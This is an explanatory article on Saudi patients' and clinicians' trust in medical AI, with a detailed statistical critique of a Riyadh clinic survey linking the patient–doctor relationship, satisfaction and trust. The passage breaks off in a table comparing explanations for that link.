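# Trust in AI-supported healthcare in Saudi Arabia: technical performance, patient experience and the patient–doctor relationship

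## AI in Saudi healthcare and how trust in it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare is software that does work that normally requires clinical judgement, such as reading a scan, suggesting a diagnosis or answering a patient's question. Saudi Arabia has made it part of a national health reform, and researchers there have begun to survey patients, doctors and nurses about whether they trust it. The results depend a good deal on which tool respondents had in mind and how the researchers worded and scored the questions.

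### The Saudi setting

Vision 2030 is the government's plan to diversify the economy and improve public services. Its health branch, the Health Sector Transformation Program, relies heavily on digital technology. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), founded in 2019, leads national policy on data and AI, while the Ministry of Health pilots clinical applications with Saudi and foreign technology firms. The reform's best-known product is Seha Virtual Hospital, whose specialists treat patients in distant hospitals by video. *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making* (2025) describes it as the world's largest virtual hospital, which uses AI to help cope with distance and scarce resources.

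Most people have contact with the health system at a primary healthcare centre, which offers routine and preventive care. *Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Health-Related Decision-Making Among Adults* (Alharbi, Aljabri and Ali, 2026) surveyed patients at four such centres in Riyadh.

The tools vary widely. Image-reading software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray or scan. Decision-support software works inside the patient's record and may warn a doctor that two drugs are dangerous together or propose a diagnosis. Chatbots answer patients' and clinicians' questions in ordinary language. Wearables such as smart watches collect heart rate, sleep and activity data, which AI may or may not analyse.

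Philips' *AI in practice* (2026) surveyed 2,011 health professionals in ten countries, including Saudi Arabia. Across all ten, 48% used a general chatbot to talk over work, 40% had AI transcribe their notes, 36% used it for drug warnings and 32% for suggested diagnoses. Only about a quarter used it to help read X-rays or scans, the use that dominates public discussion of medical AI. Philips' regional chief executive told the business daily Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), in *Philips: 95% of health practitioners in Saudi Arabia use artificial intelligence*, that Saudi hospitals use the company's AI-supported products in radiology, patient monitoring and remote intensive care.

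### How much AI is in use

Published figures for AI uptake in Saudi healthcare range from under a tenth to nearly all of those studied. In *Exploring the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence in Saudi Arabia's Healthcare Sector*, Bayer and Eisawi (2025) searched the public websites and social media accounts of 34 hospitals on a Newsweek ranking. In *Attitudes, perceptions, and factors influencing the adoption of artificial intelligence*, Alrashed and Alsaheil (2026) questioned professionals, recruiting them through WhatsApp, LinkedIn, email and direct contact with hospitals and clinics.

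Two more figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Philips makes scanners and monitoring systems that contain AI. EY, a consultancy with a health practice in the region, surveyed consumers and launched the results at a technology conference in Riyadh with a press release, *Saudi Arabia is outpacing global peers in AI and digital health adoption* (2026). The Saudi Internet Report from the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, the national telecoms regulator, is a useful comparison for both. Arab News' *Saudi AI tool adoption more than doubles to 45.2%* (2026) gives the report's main numbers.

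| Source | Population | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayer and Eisawi | 34 leading hospitals | AI in patient care, according to the hospital's public pages | 8.82% |
| Alrashed and Alsaheil | 521 health professionals, March 2026 | Ever having used medical AI | 51.2% |
| Philips, in Al-Eqtisadiah | Health professionals in Philips' 2026 survey | Using AI at work | "up to" 95% |
| EY | 1,002 consumers, 2026 | Using AI tools for health information | 69% |
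| Telecoms regulator, in Arab News | Internet users, 2025 | Using AI tools for any purpose | 45.2% |

The lowest figure, 8.82%, represents three of 34 hospitals. It includes only AI use that was publicized online, so a hospital that ran AI in its radiology department without announcing it would count as having none, as would one whose doctors consulted chatbots on their own phones. The second case seems to be common. Philips surveyed 200 Saudi professionals and found that 83% turned to personal AI tools when workplace ones fell short, the highest share of the ten countries. The hospital count is also old for this technology, since it started from a 2023 ranking. By July 2026, Arab News' *How AI is revolutionizing Saudi healthcare* (2026) was describing AI as past the pilot stage.

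The 51.2% includes anyone who had used an AI tool, so a doctor who had tried one once would answer yes, although Alrashed and Alsaheil describe the result in their abstract as "actual clinical use". Among physicians, 66.9% had used medical AI, compared with 40.0% of nurses. Nurses outnumber doctors in the Saudi workforce but made up only 14% of the sample, so a sample with the true mix of jobs would probably have produced a lower total. An earlier Saudi survey that Alrashed and Alsaheil cite found that 31.6% of professionals used AI.

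Philips' 95% figure uses the broadest definition. Its survey defines an AI-enabled tool as any technology in a healthcare setting with some AI capability, including scheduling and note-taking tools, whether or not the AI is visible to the user and whether the employer supplies the tool or the clinician brings it on a personal device. A clinician with a modern phone and an electronic record system would find it hard to answer no under this definition. The figure comes from an interview with the company's regional chief executive and does not appear in its global report.

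EY's 69% is harder to reconcile with the official number. Within one population and one year, the share of people who use AI for health information cannot exceed the share who use AI at all. Growth may explain some of the difference, because the regulator's figure more than doubled during 2025. The rest is probably due to who answered. The regulator found AI use at 55.7% among internet users in their twenties and 14.8% among those aged 60 to 74, so a survey that reaches mainly young, well-connected people will produce a high figure. EY does not say in its release how it recruited its respondents, but 78% of them tracked their health digitally.

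These figures may all be correct. Together they suggest that AI has reached individual Saudis through their phones faster than it has reached the formal procedures of Saudi hospitals. This matters for every survey of trust, because a patient asked to rate "AI" in a waiting room may be thinking of a chatbot she used last week, and may never have knowingly encountered a clinical system.

### Trust and its neighbours

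Surveys in this field use several related words, sometimes interchangeably. An invented case helps to distinguish them. A woman with diabetes visits a primary care centre in Riyadh. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, before it affects sight, so a nurse photographs her eyes and a computer program checks the photographs for signs of disease.

*Trustworthiness* refers to whether the program deserves to be relied on. For example, a program might find 95 of every 100 diseased eyes when the photograph is sharp, and 70 when it is blurred. Those rates would be the same whether or not anyone in the clinic believed its output.

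*Trust* is the woman's willingness to rely on that output, for instance by going home reassured when the program finds nothing. *Trust in AI*, a review of 329 papers by Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024), uses a wider definition that also includes sharing tasks and information with the system. The Saudi patient survey measures only how far people agree with a few statements.

*Calibrated trust* rises and falls with how reliable the system is. It is more realistic to expect this of the nurse, who accepts the result from a sharp photograph and asks for a second opinion on a blurred one. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of getting this wrong. Misuse is trusting a system beyond its abilities, as when the nurse sends the woman home on the basis of a blurred picture. Disuse is distrusting a system that works, as when she refers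 every patient to an eye specialist whatever the program finds. A trust score alone cannot show which of these is happening, because it does not measure the system's accuracy. Whether a rise in average trust is good or bad therefore depends on how reliable the tool is.

*Acceptability* concerns how the tool is used in care. The woman might agree to software that sorts photographs for an eye specialist to check, but refuse the same software if no specialist will look at them, even if she thinks it is equally accurate in both cases.

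*Intention* is what she says she will do, such as coming back for the same screening next year, and *use* is what happens. The two can differ widely. Alrashed and Alsaheil cite a nationwide survey of physicians and nurses in which 72.75% reported positive intentions towards medical AI and 19.11% had used it in practice. Use can also occur without trust. If the centre routinely runs every photograph through the program, the woman's care involves AI whether or not she trusts it.

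Commercial summaries can conflate these terms. EY states at the top of its release that 89% of Saudi consumers see AI as a complement to clinical expertise. Further down, 89% is the share who trust healthcare professionals, which EY presents as proof of their views on AI. Trust in professionals doesn't establish that consumers see AI as a complement, because a patient could trust her doctor completely and still not want AI used in her care.

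### The scales

The trust measure in the Riyadh survey descends from the Trust in Automation Scale, twelve statements about machines that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. McGrath and colleagues cut it to three, the Short Trust in Automation Scale or S-TIAS:

- "I am confident in the AI assistant"
- "The AI assistant is reliable"
- "I can trust the AI assistant"

Respondents rate each from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"), and the average is the trust score.

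McGrath and colleagues chose the three statements using two online studies, each with 270 Americans. Participants read a short story about an AI system, such as a self-driving car, an assistant that recommends phone plans or a medical diagnosis app, and then rated it on all twelve statements. The three chosen statements were among those that most closely tracked the total score and participants' stated intention to follow the system's advice. Statements about honesty, such as whether the system "has integrity", tracked these measures less closely and were left out.

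Two further studies, with 182 and 180 participants, tested the short form against the long one. Participants who read that the phone-plan assistant had served them well gave it an average of 5.22 on the short form, compared with 2.66 among those who read that it had served them badly. The gap was similar when the story was about honesty, with averages of 5.30 for an impartial assistant and 2.92 for one that pushed sponsored plans without disclosing it.

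Suspicion about motives therefore affects scores on the scale even though no statement mentions motives. The scores don't distinguish that suspicion from doubts about competence. A patient who thinks a hospital bought its AI to save money and one who thinks the AI misreads scans could both score 2, but a clinic would need to respond to them quite differently.

The original evidence for the short form also comes from a different setting. McGrath and colleagues tested it on a phone-plan assistant with American participants, whereas Alharbi and colleagues used it in Saudi Arabia to measure trust in AI in health decisions generally. Alharbi and colleagues cite validated Arabic versions of their two patient questionnaires but not of the trust scale. They do report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.96 for the scale. Alpha measures how closely the answers to a scale's items move together, with a maximum of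 1. A high value is expected when three statements are so alike in meaning, and it does not show whether respondents had the same thing in mind when they read "AI".

The two patient questionnaires cover experience of care. Patients use the nine-item Patient–Doctor Relationship Questionnaire (PDRQ-9) to rate their relationship with their doctor, including whether the doctor understands them and has time for them. The 18-item Patient Satisfaction Questionnaire (PSQ-18) covers care more broadly, including technical quality, cost and ease of getting an appointment. It also has items on the doctor's manner and communication, so it overlaps with the PDRQ-9, and patients who score high on one will tend to score high on the other.

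Both questionnaires normally offer five answer options, so the highest possible average is 5. In the Riyadh study, however, Alharbi and colleagues report mean scores of 7.51 for the patient–doctor relationship and 5.67 for satisfaction. They must have used longer answer scales, but they do not give the ranges, so it is hard to say whether 5.67 means patients were very satisfied or lukewarm.

Surveys of professionals tend to start from a different place, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), a model that Venkatesh and colleagues built to predict whether people will take up a new technology at work. Three beliefs feed into intention:

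- *Performance expectancy*: the belief that the tool will improve one's results at work.
- *Effort expectancy*: the belief that it will be easy to use.
- *Social influence*: the sense that people who matter think one should use it.

Intention then combines with *facilitating conditions*, meaning organisational and technical support, to produce actual use. The nurse with the retinal camera might find the program useful and simple, have a supervisor who favours it, and still not use it because the clinic's network is too slow to send the pictures.

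The original model does not include trust. Alrashed and Alsaheil used a version with answers from 1 to 5 that adds *perceived risk*, a person's worry about harms such as errors or loss of privacy. Performance expectancy measures what the nurse believes about the program, not how well it actually performs, so she could rate it 5 out of 5 without ever having seen an accuracy figure.

### Reading the statistics

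Most of the Saudi studies rest on regression, a method that predicts one quantity from several others at once. For trust in AI, a simple version looks like this:

trust = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × satisfaction + *b*₂ × relationship + *b*₃ × age + error

Each *b* is a regression coefficient, the predicted difference in trust between two people who are one unit apart on that variable and identical on the others in the equation. Alharbi and colleagues, for example, report a coefficient of 0.54 for satisfaction. With the other variables equal, a patient who is one point more satisfied than another is predicted to score 0.54 points higher on the seven-point trust scale. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from 0.18 to 0.90, so the true association could be much weaker or stronger.

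Whether 0.54 is large depends on the size of a one-point difference in satisfaction. That difference is very large in this sample, where the standard deviation of satisfaction, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average, was only 0.53. Patients one point apart therefore had quite different experiences.

A standardised coefficient deals with this by expressing every variable in units of its own standard deviation. It is the raw coefficient multiplied by the predictor's standard deviation and divided by the outcome's, here 0.54 × 0.53 ÷ 1.70, or about 0.17. A patient one standard deviation above another in satisfaction would be about a sixth of a standard deviation higher in trust, a modest association. By comparison, McGrath and colleagues found a standardised coefficient of 0.75 between S-TIAS scores and intention to follow the assistant. It is not always clear which kind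 of coefficient a paper reports. Alharbi and colleagues label theirs β, a letter many researchers reserve for standardised values, but their coefficients are in raw points.

Mediation analysis splits an association into an indirect part, which runs through a third variable, and a direct part, which does not. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra point of closeness to the doctor goes with 0.5 points more satisfaction, and each extra point of satisfaction goes with 0.4 points more trust in AI. The indirect part is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If, among equally satisfied patients, each extra point of closeness goes with 0.30 points less trust, the direct part is −0.30 and the total is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10.

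The two parts have opposite signs and largely cancel, so the total alone shows almost no association. Statisticians call it suppression when an association appears or grows only after controlling for a correlated variable. Suppression can reveal a real association, but the result can be fragile when the two predictors overlap as much as the relationship and satisfaction questionnaires do, because few patients may be equally satisfied but less close to their doctor.

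The calculation also assumes that closeness comes before satisfaction, and satisfaction before trust. A cross-sectional survey cannot test that order because each person answers only once. Satisfied patients may come to trust AI, or people with a generally positive view of medicine may rate both highly. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same patients over time or run an experiment.

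Nearly all the Saudi academic surveys also rely on convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to reach. In Riyadh, patients found the questionnaire through a QR code on a notice board or on a form from a nurse. The four centres recorded 5,360 adult visitors during the study, and the analysis included 543, about one in ten. Of those, 74% were men and 40% were aged 18 to 25. Patients who scan a code to answer questions about AI on a phone are probably more comfortable with technology than those who don't, so the average trust score is weak evidence about Riyadh's patients as a whole and weaker still about Saudi adults. A larger sample would not correct this bias, and a margin of error does not account for it. The margin of 6.9 percentage points that Philips gives for its Saudi professionals covers only random sampling error and assumes that the sample was random.

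Comparisons between groups within such a sample are usually more reliable than its percentages. If older respondents trust AI less than younger ones who came through the same QR code, the code alone is unlikely to explain the difference. It could still affect the size of the difference, because older patients who are comfortable scanning codes are less typical of their age group than younger ones who are. The age gap among all the clinics' visitors could well be wider than the one the survey found.

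## The patient–doctor relationship, satisfaction and trust in AI: the Riyadh clinic survey

Alharbi and colleagues studied whether patients' satisfaction with ordinary care and their relationship with their doctor affect their trust in AI. They proposed that the relationship affects trust partly through satisfaction. Patients who were closer to their doctors trusted AI less. More satisfied patients trusted it more, but only when compared with patients who were equally close to their doctors. Age made more difference than either factor.

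### The survey and its results

The researchers surveyed visitors to the four Riyadh centres in October and November 2025. Of the 5,360 visitors, 625 completed the survey. The researchers report analysing 543 of these responses, or 10.1% of visitors, after removing those missing important answers.

Patients rated their care, their doctor and their trust in AI. They also gave their age, sex, education, height, weight and number of recent medical visits, and said whether they had a chronic disease, took regular medication or worked in medicine. Trust in AI averaged 4.49 on the seven-point scale, a little above the midpoint of 4, but varied a good deal between patients (standard deviation 1.70).

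The table shows the main results of the regression. Each row compares people who are alike on everything else in the equation.

| Comparison | Difference in trust, in points | 95% confidence interval | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, one point higher | 0.54 | 0.18 to 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Relationship with doctor, one point higher | −0.34 | −0.48 to −0.20 | −0.27 |
| Aged 26–44, compared with 18–25 | −0.41 | −0.80 to −0.02 | −0.24 |
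| Aged 45–65, compared with 18–25 | −0.70 | −1.10 to −0.31 | −0.41 |
| Aged 65 and over, compared with 18–25 | −1.54 | −2.14 to −0.93 | −0.91 |
| Women, compared with men | −0.31 | −0.65 to 0.02 | −0.18 |

Education, body mass index and the number of medical visits had no clear association with trust, and the difference between women and men could be due to chance.

The last column uses the same conversion that turned satisfaction's 0.54 into 0.17. Relationship scores were more spread out than satisfaction scores, with a standard deviation of 1.35, so the relationship coefficient becomes −0.34 × 1.35 ÷ 1.70 = −0.27. The relationship therefore has the stronger association of the two, even though its raw coefficient is smaller. The age coefficient is only divided by 1.70, giving −1.54 ÷ 1.70 = −0.91, because a patient either belongs to an age group or doesn't.

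Patients at the 75th percentile of satisfaction scored 0.52 points higher on satisfaction than those at the 25th, and the regression predicts 0.28 points more trust in AI for them. For the patient–doctor relationship, the gap between the same percentiles is 2.2 points, and the regression predicts 0.75 points less trust for patients with the higher score. The predicted difference in trust between the youngest and oldest age groups is 1.54 points, more than the other two differences combined.

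This comparison could overstate the importance of age, since only 11% of respondents were 65 or over. But a rough calculation from the published coefficients, which allows for the size of each group, suggests that age accounts for about 8% of the variation in trust and the two scores for care together account for about 4%. The estimate for the oldest group is based on 60 people at most and has a wide confidence interval, but even the smallest difference in that interval, 0.93 points, is larger than the predicted gap between the quartiles on either score.

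Alharbi and colleagues write that trust in AI is "strongly influenced by psychosocial and relational factors". Their coefficients support an association, but not a strong one.

### Why satisfaction matters only after adjustment

Without any adjustment, satisfied patients as a group trusted AI about as much as dissatisfied ones. The correlation between satisfaction and trust, which can run from −1 to 1, was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.12. The relationship score's correlation with trust was −0.11, which is weak but probably not due to chance. Satisfaction was positively associated with trust only when the researchers put both scores into the same equation. This effect is called suppression, and Alharbi and colleagues give it as the likely explanation.

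The published figures are enough to reconstruct roughly how it happened. The missing ingredient is the correlation between satisfaction and the relationship, which the article does not state but which its check for overlapping predictors makes it possible to estimate. That check uses the variance inflation factor (VIF), which measures how much less certain a coefficient becomes because its predictor overlaps with the others. The researchers give the square roots of the factors, 1.41 for satisfaction and 1.40 for the relationship, so the factors themselves are about 1.99 and 1.96. The factor is linked to the overlap by

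VIF = 1 ÷ (1 − *R*²)

where *R*² is the share of a predictor's variation that the other predictors account for. A factor of 1.99 means an *R*² of 0.50, and the square root of that is about 0.70. The other predictors barely overlap with anything, so nearly all of this must be the two scores overlapping with each other. Their correlation is therefore roughly 0.7.

With two predictors, the standardised coefficient for each is its own correlation with trust, minus the part it shares with the other predictor, divided by the proportion of variation that the two do not share:

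satisfaction: (0.03 − (−0.11 × 0.70)) ÷ (1 − 0.70²) = 0.107 ÷ 0.51 = 0.21

relationship: (−0.11 − (0.03 × 0.70)) ÷ (1 − 0.70²) = −0.131 ÷ 0.51 = −0.26

The published regression gives 0.17 and −0.27. The match is close for a calculation that ignores age and the other variables in the regression. The calculation is a reconstruction from published figures, not a reanalysis of the patients' answers, which the researchers have not shared for privacy reasons.

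Most of the coefficient for satisfaction comes from the relationship's negative correlation with trust. Of the 0.107 on the top line, only 0.03 is satisfaction's own correlation with trust. The other 0.077 comes from the relationship's correlation, which enters the calculation because the two scores overlap. The result is therefore sensitive to that correlation, which is small and has a confidence interval from −0.19 to −0.02. If its true value were −0.02 and the other figures stayed the same, the coefficient for satisfaction would fall from 0.21 to 0.09, and the one for the relationship would shrink from −0.26 to −0.08.

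Two invented patients, Noura and Fahad, have the same overall satisfaction score. Noura adores her doctor, but she waits weeks for an appointment and struggles with the cost. Fahad finds his doctor brusque, but he gets appointments quickly at a well-equipped clinic and pays little. The regression coefficient of −0.34 for the patient–doctor relationship means that patients like Noura tend to trust AI less than patients like Fahad.

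Noura may trust AI less because she is closer to her doctor. But the satisfaction score includes the doctor's behaviour, so if she has the same total as Fahad and likes her doctor much more, she is probably less happy with something else at the clinic. The negative coefficient could therefore reflect distrust of AI among people whose clinics are slow, expensive or badly equipped. The regression can't separate these explanations.

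The wording of the two questionnaires shows how much they overlap. Hegazy, Farahat and colleagues (2021) tested the Arabic versions on 434 patients in Suez, Egypt, and listed every item in *Validation of the Patient-Doctor Relationship and Patient Satisfaction Questionnaire*. The relationship questionnaire asks whether the doctor has enough time, is easy to reach and deserves the patient's trust. The satisfaction questionnaire asks whether the doctor is friendly, rushes the examination, ignores what the patient says or gives the patient reason to doubt his abilities.

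Some researchers treat the relationship questionnaire as a measure of satisfaction. Zenger, Schaefert and colleagues (2014) tested it on 2,275 Germans and call its average score a "satisfaction index" in *Validation of the Patient-Doctor-Relationship Questionnaire (PDRQ-9)*. Among 489 people with chronic pain, the score had a correlation of 0.51 with satisfaction with their pain treatment. However, the questionnaire's designers meant to distinguish the relationship from satisfaction. Van Der Feltz-Cornelis, who led the team that created it, and de Beurs (2026) explain in *The patient-doctor relationship questionnaire (PDRQ-9)* that it leaves out quality of care and technical matters to concentrate on how helpful the doctor seems to the patient.

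There are still two reasons to take the negative association between the patient–doctor relationship and trust in AI seriously. First, it was present, though weak, before any adjustment. Second, it runs against a common survey bias. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and because the relationship and trust scales consist entirely of favourable statements, these people would score high on both and create a positive correlation. The satisfaction questionnaire is less prone to this bias because agreement with some of its items means dissatisfaction, and researchers reverse those answers before averaging, according to the scoring rules in MACS Healthy Aging's *Health Care Satisfaction*. If habitual agreement affected the Riyadh answers, the true link between a closer patient–doctor relationship and distrust of AI would be stronger than the published one.

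Age could have the opposite effect. A Spanish study in the review by Van Der Feltz-Cornelis and de Beurs found that older patients tend to rate their doctors more highly, and older patients in Riyadh trusted AI less. The regression adjusts for age only in broad bands, with men of 46 and 63 in the same band, so some of the apparent influence of a close relationship may be due to age.

### The mediation analysis

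Alharbi and colleagues then divided the association between the patient–doctor relationship and trust in AI into the part that runs through satisfaction and the rest. They used the same predictors as before, plus chronic disease, medication and work in medicine. They calculated confidence intervals by repeating the analysis on 5,000 random resamples of their data.

| Part of the association | Estimate, in points of trust | 95% confidence interval |
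|---|---|---|
| Indirect, through satisfaction | 0.138 | 0.043 to 0.246 |
| Direct | −0.313 | −0.456 to −0.160 |
| Total | −0.175 | −0.267 to −0.071 |

Patients who were closer to their doctors were more satisfied, and among patients equally close to their doctors, the more satisfied ones trusted AI more. Closeness therefore had a positive indirect association with trust in AI, through satisfaction. The direct association was negative and more than twice as large, so overall, patients who were closer to their doctors trusted AI less.

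The total effect describes actual patients, because a patient who is closer to her doctor is usually more satisfied as well. A patient one standard deviation closer than another would score about 0.24 points lower on the seven-point trust scale. *manymome* (Cheung and Cheung, 2023), a paper on software for this kind of analysis, standardises indirect effects in the same way as ordinary coefficients. For the Riyadh figures, this gives an indirect effect of 0.11, a direct effect of −0.25 and a total effect of −0.14. A direct effect larger in magnitude than the total is the usual sign of suppression in a mediation analysis, and is one of the criteria in *Functional Haplotype of LIPC Induces Triglyceride-Mediated Suppression of HDL-C Levels*, a genetic study of cholesterol.

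The researchers also report a "proportion mediated" of −0.788, or −78.8%, which is the indirect part divided by the total (0.138 ÷ −0.175). This ratio can be read as a share when the direct and indirect parts have the same sign. If the indirect part were 0.05 and the total 0.20, for example, a quarter of the association would run through the third variable. In Riyadh the two parts have opposite signs, so the ratio is not a share. It means only that the indirect part is about four fifths the size of the total and has the opposite sign.

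Because each patient answered only once, the data also fit the reverse order, in which satisfaction makes patients feel closer to their doctors. With the reconstructed coefficients, satisfaction would then have a direct association of 0.21 with trust and an indirect one of −0.18 through the relationship (0.70 × −0.26), adding up to the original 0.03. The correlations are identical under both orders. Alharbi and colleagues accept that their data cannot show which order is right, and define their "effects" as associations that imply no causal order. They are less careful in the abstract, where they write that relationships "influenced" trust.

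Their practical advice is that better satisfaction could partly offset the lower trust found among patients close to their doctors. If the associations are causal, a clinic that improved these relationships would see trust in AI fall slightly, since the total effect of −0.175 already includes the benefit of greater satisfaction. Trust would rise at a clinic that raised satisfaction by shortening waiting times, without changing how patients felt about their doctors. The advice makes sense for the second clinic, but a general programme of "patient-centred care" would probably change both patients' relationships with their doctors and other sources of satisfaction, so its effect on trust could go either way.

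### Errors and gaps in the published figures

In the discussion, Alharbi and colleagues attribute the suppression to an inverse correlation between the relationship score and satisfaction. This contradicts their own mediation analysis. The indirect effect is the coefficient from relationship to satisfaction multiplied by the coefficient from satisfaction to trust. The product (0.138) and the second coefficient (0.54) are both positive, so the first must be too. Dividing the product by the second coefficient gives about 0.26 points of satisfaction for each point of relationship, or 0.65 in standardised terms, close to the 0.7 estimated from the inflation factors. In the two-predictor formula, a correlation of −0.70 would also give a satisfaction coefficient of −0.09, whereas the published one is clearly positive.

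The mean scores, 5.67 for satisfaction and 7.51 for the relationship, are also puzzling. Longer answer scales would explain them, but the Arabic versions that Hegazy and colleagues tested have the usual five options, and for the relationship a scoring error is more likely. The average of nine whole-number answers must be a multiple of one ninth, but the published median of 7.40 isn't. It is exactly 37 ÷ 5. The lower and upper quartiles, 6.80 and 9.00, are exactly 34 ÷ 5 and 45 ÷ 5, and 45 is the highest possible total for nine five-point answers. The researchers seem to have divided each patient's total by five instead of nine, which would happen if they averaged ten spreadsheet columns containing the nine answers and their sum.

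On that reading, the mean total is about 37.6 out of 45, which is an ordinary result. The German average in Zenger and colleagues is 37.1. Van Der Feltz-Cornelis and de Beurs calculate an average of 34.2 across 23,343 patients in many countries, with a standard deviation of 6.7 that almost matches Riyadh's corrected 6.8. Earlier patients in the region were more critical, averaging 33.1 in Oman and 25.9 in a group of Saudi women with chronic diseases, according to the same review.

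Dividing by the wrong number changes the units but not the standardised associations. If the corrected upper quartile is the highest possible score, at least a quarter of patients gave their doctor full marks on every question. The survey therefore cannot distinguish a good relationship from an exceptionally close one, though it is better at identifying poor ones. Van Der Feltz-Cornelis and de Beurs suggest that a total of 34 or less indicates a relationship in difficulty, and about a quarter of the Riyadh patients scored that low. The finding that patients close to their doctors trust AI less may partly mean that patients who get on badly with their doctors trust it more.

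No equally simple rule explains the mean of 5.67 for satisfaction, and the reliability figures suggest an error there too. Eighteen items with the published average correlation of 0.29 should have a standardised Cronbach's alpha of about 0.88, but the researchers report 0.92, which would fit about 27 items. They may have included subtotals in the calculation by mistake. The two questionnaires also have 27 items in total, so the researchers may instead have included the relationship items in the satisfaction score. In that case, part of the overlap behind the suppression would be artificial. The researchers could settle this by checking their files.

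Other discrepancies are smaller:

- Of the 625 people who completed the survey, 97 have no trust score. That leaves 528 for any analysis of trust, not 543, and lowers the participation rate to 9.9%.
- The coefficient for satisfaction is 0.54 with a standard error of 0.18. The ratio of 3 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.003, where the article has "<0.001". Rounding cannot account for the difference, although the result remains statistically significant.
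- Patients reported an average of 7.48 medical visits in six months, with a standard deviation of 60.48. Those two figures are possible together only if at least one person entered roughly 500 visits or more. The researchers used a logarithm to limit the influence of extreme answers, but they evidently kept some that cannot be true.

These mistakes do not overturn the main pattern, and the reconstruction suggests that the regression is largely consistent with the correlations. But they make the exact values less reliable, particularly for satisfaction, where both the scale and what the score includes are uncertain.

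The low participation rate and the 74% male sample are more serious limitations. Alharbi and colleagues do not report whether the associations were the same for the 141 women. Patients who took a form from a nurse may also have felt pressure to speak well of the clinic. The researchers acknowledge that self-reported answers can be biased in this way, that participation was modest, that clinic visitors differ from the general public and that people with missing answers may differ from the rest. They cite as strengths that the survey covered several centres and a range of ages and educational levels, in a country with little earlier evidence on patients' views of medical AI.

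### Performance was never in the comparison

Alharbi and colleagues argue from their results that trust in AI grows out of the trust people already have in their health system and is not a separate kind of trust. They write that efforts to increase it "should not focus exclusively on technical performance or explainability" but should also strengthen communication and continuity of care. This position is reasonable, and it is modest because it still allows for work on performance and explainability. The survey did not compare relationships with performance, so it does not show that relationships matter more, though a reader could easily draw that conclusion.

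The questionnaire did not name a tool, tell patients how accurate AI was or ask whether an AI system had ever been right or wrong about their health. A regression can estimate the importance only of factors that the researchers measured and that differ between respondents. Patients' beliefs about AI's performance are therefore part of the unexplained variation, which is most of the variation in trust. Alharbi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure previous exposure to AI, digital health literacy or experience with AI health tools.

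One of the three statements on the trust scale is that the AI is reliable, so the scale already partly measures patients' beliefs about performance. Adding a question about performance would therefore not have been enough. If the researchers had also used perceived reliability to predict trust, they would have been predicting the scale partly from itself, and performance would almost automatically have been the strongest predictor.

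Trust scores change when researchers vary performance, as in the phone-plan experiments by McGrath and colleagues. In their story about a medical diagnosis app, people who read that it had worked well gave it 4.66 on the full twelve-statement scale, compared with 2.66 from those who read that it had worked badly, a gap of nearly two standard deviations. In Riyadh, a difference of one standard deviation in the patient–doctor relationship was associated with a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation in trust. The sizes of these effects cannot be compared directly, because McGrath and colleagues wrote their stories to make the contrast obvious, while the Riyadh patients differed only as much as patients naturally do.

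The same experiments cast some doubt on whether trust in AI is an extension of trust in people. In the two studies that tested the short scale, trust in the assistant had correlations of −0.02 and 0.14 with a general tendency to trust other people, neither distinguishable from zero. Its correlations with a general tendency to trust machines were somewhat stronger, at 0.31 and 0.24. These results don't refute Alharbi and colleagues, because trusting people in general is different from trusting one's own doctor or hospital. But the results do suggest that any explanation of trust in AI should include attitudes to machines, which Alharbi and colleagues did not measure.

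To support the negative association with the patient–doctor relationship, the Riyadh paper cites Longoni and colleagues on why patients resist medical AI. However, the entry in its reference list is Pezzo and Beckstead's reply to that work. The reply's title states that patients prefer AI to a human provider if the AI is better, which again points to performance.

To compare directly how technical performance and the patient–doctor relationship affect trust, researchers would need to vary performance. They could ask patients about their relationships with their doctors, then randomly tell each patient that a specific tool, such as the eye-screening program in the earlier example, misses either 5% or 30% of diseased eyes. They could then measure how much trust changes with the error rate, how much it differs between patients with good and poor relationships, and whether patients who are close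 to their doctors pay less attention to the error rate.

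## Why closeness to a doctor might lower trust in AI, or raise it

With other factors equal, Riyadh patients who rated their doctor a point higher trusted AI about a third of a point less. Alharbi and colleagues suggest that these patients rely on their doctor's judgement and see less need for AI. They did not test this explanation, and there are at least three others. But studies elsewhere have found that people who trust their doctors or health system expect more from AI. Both findings could be right, because the surveys asked about trust in different things.

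### Four explanations

Noura, the invented patient who adores her doctor, and Fahad, who finds his brusque, can illustrate the explanations.

Alharbi and colleagues propose *substitution* as the explanation. Noura can ask her doctor about any symptom and believes what he tells her, so AI has little to add. This explains why she might not use AI, but not why she would think it unreliable, and the Riyadh trust scale covers confidence and reliability, not need. To explain lower trust, substitution needs a further step, which may be that Noura never tries AI and so never gains confidence in it, or that she compares it with her doctor and rates it lower.

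*Trust transfer* works in the opposite direction. Noura cannot judge an eye-screening program herself, so she relies on her judgment of her doctor and assumes he would not use a bad program. The closer she is to him, the more she should trust the program, as long as he endorses it.

*Threat* means that Noura sees AI as a danger to a relationship she values. She may fear shorter appointments, or a doctor who reads conclusions off a screen. She has more to lose than Fahad, so she should be warier than he is of AI that takes over conversation or judgement, but not of AI that books appointments. Alharbi and colleagues also mention fear of depersonalised care, but they attribute it to patients who have weak relationships with their doctors. That fear would make distant patients trust AI less, which is the opposite of what the researchers found.

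In the *reverse-order* explanation, Fahad's doctor rushes him, so he takes his questions to a chatbot that is available at any hour. He comes to trust it, and may then rate his doctor even lower by comparison. In that case, the Riyadh result mainly reflects disappointed patients, and AI partly influences the patient–doctor relationship.

The explanations make different predictions about AI that a patient's own doctor uses and AI that the patient uses alone.

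| Explanation | AI used by the patient's own doctor | AI used without a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Closeness makes little difference | Close patients want it less, and may trust it less |
| Trust transfer | Close patients trust it more | Closeness makes little difference |
| Threat | Close patients trust it less if it takes over conversation or judgement | Close patients trust it less |
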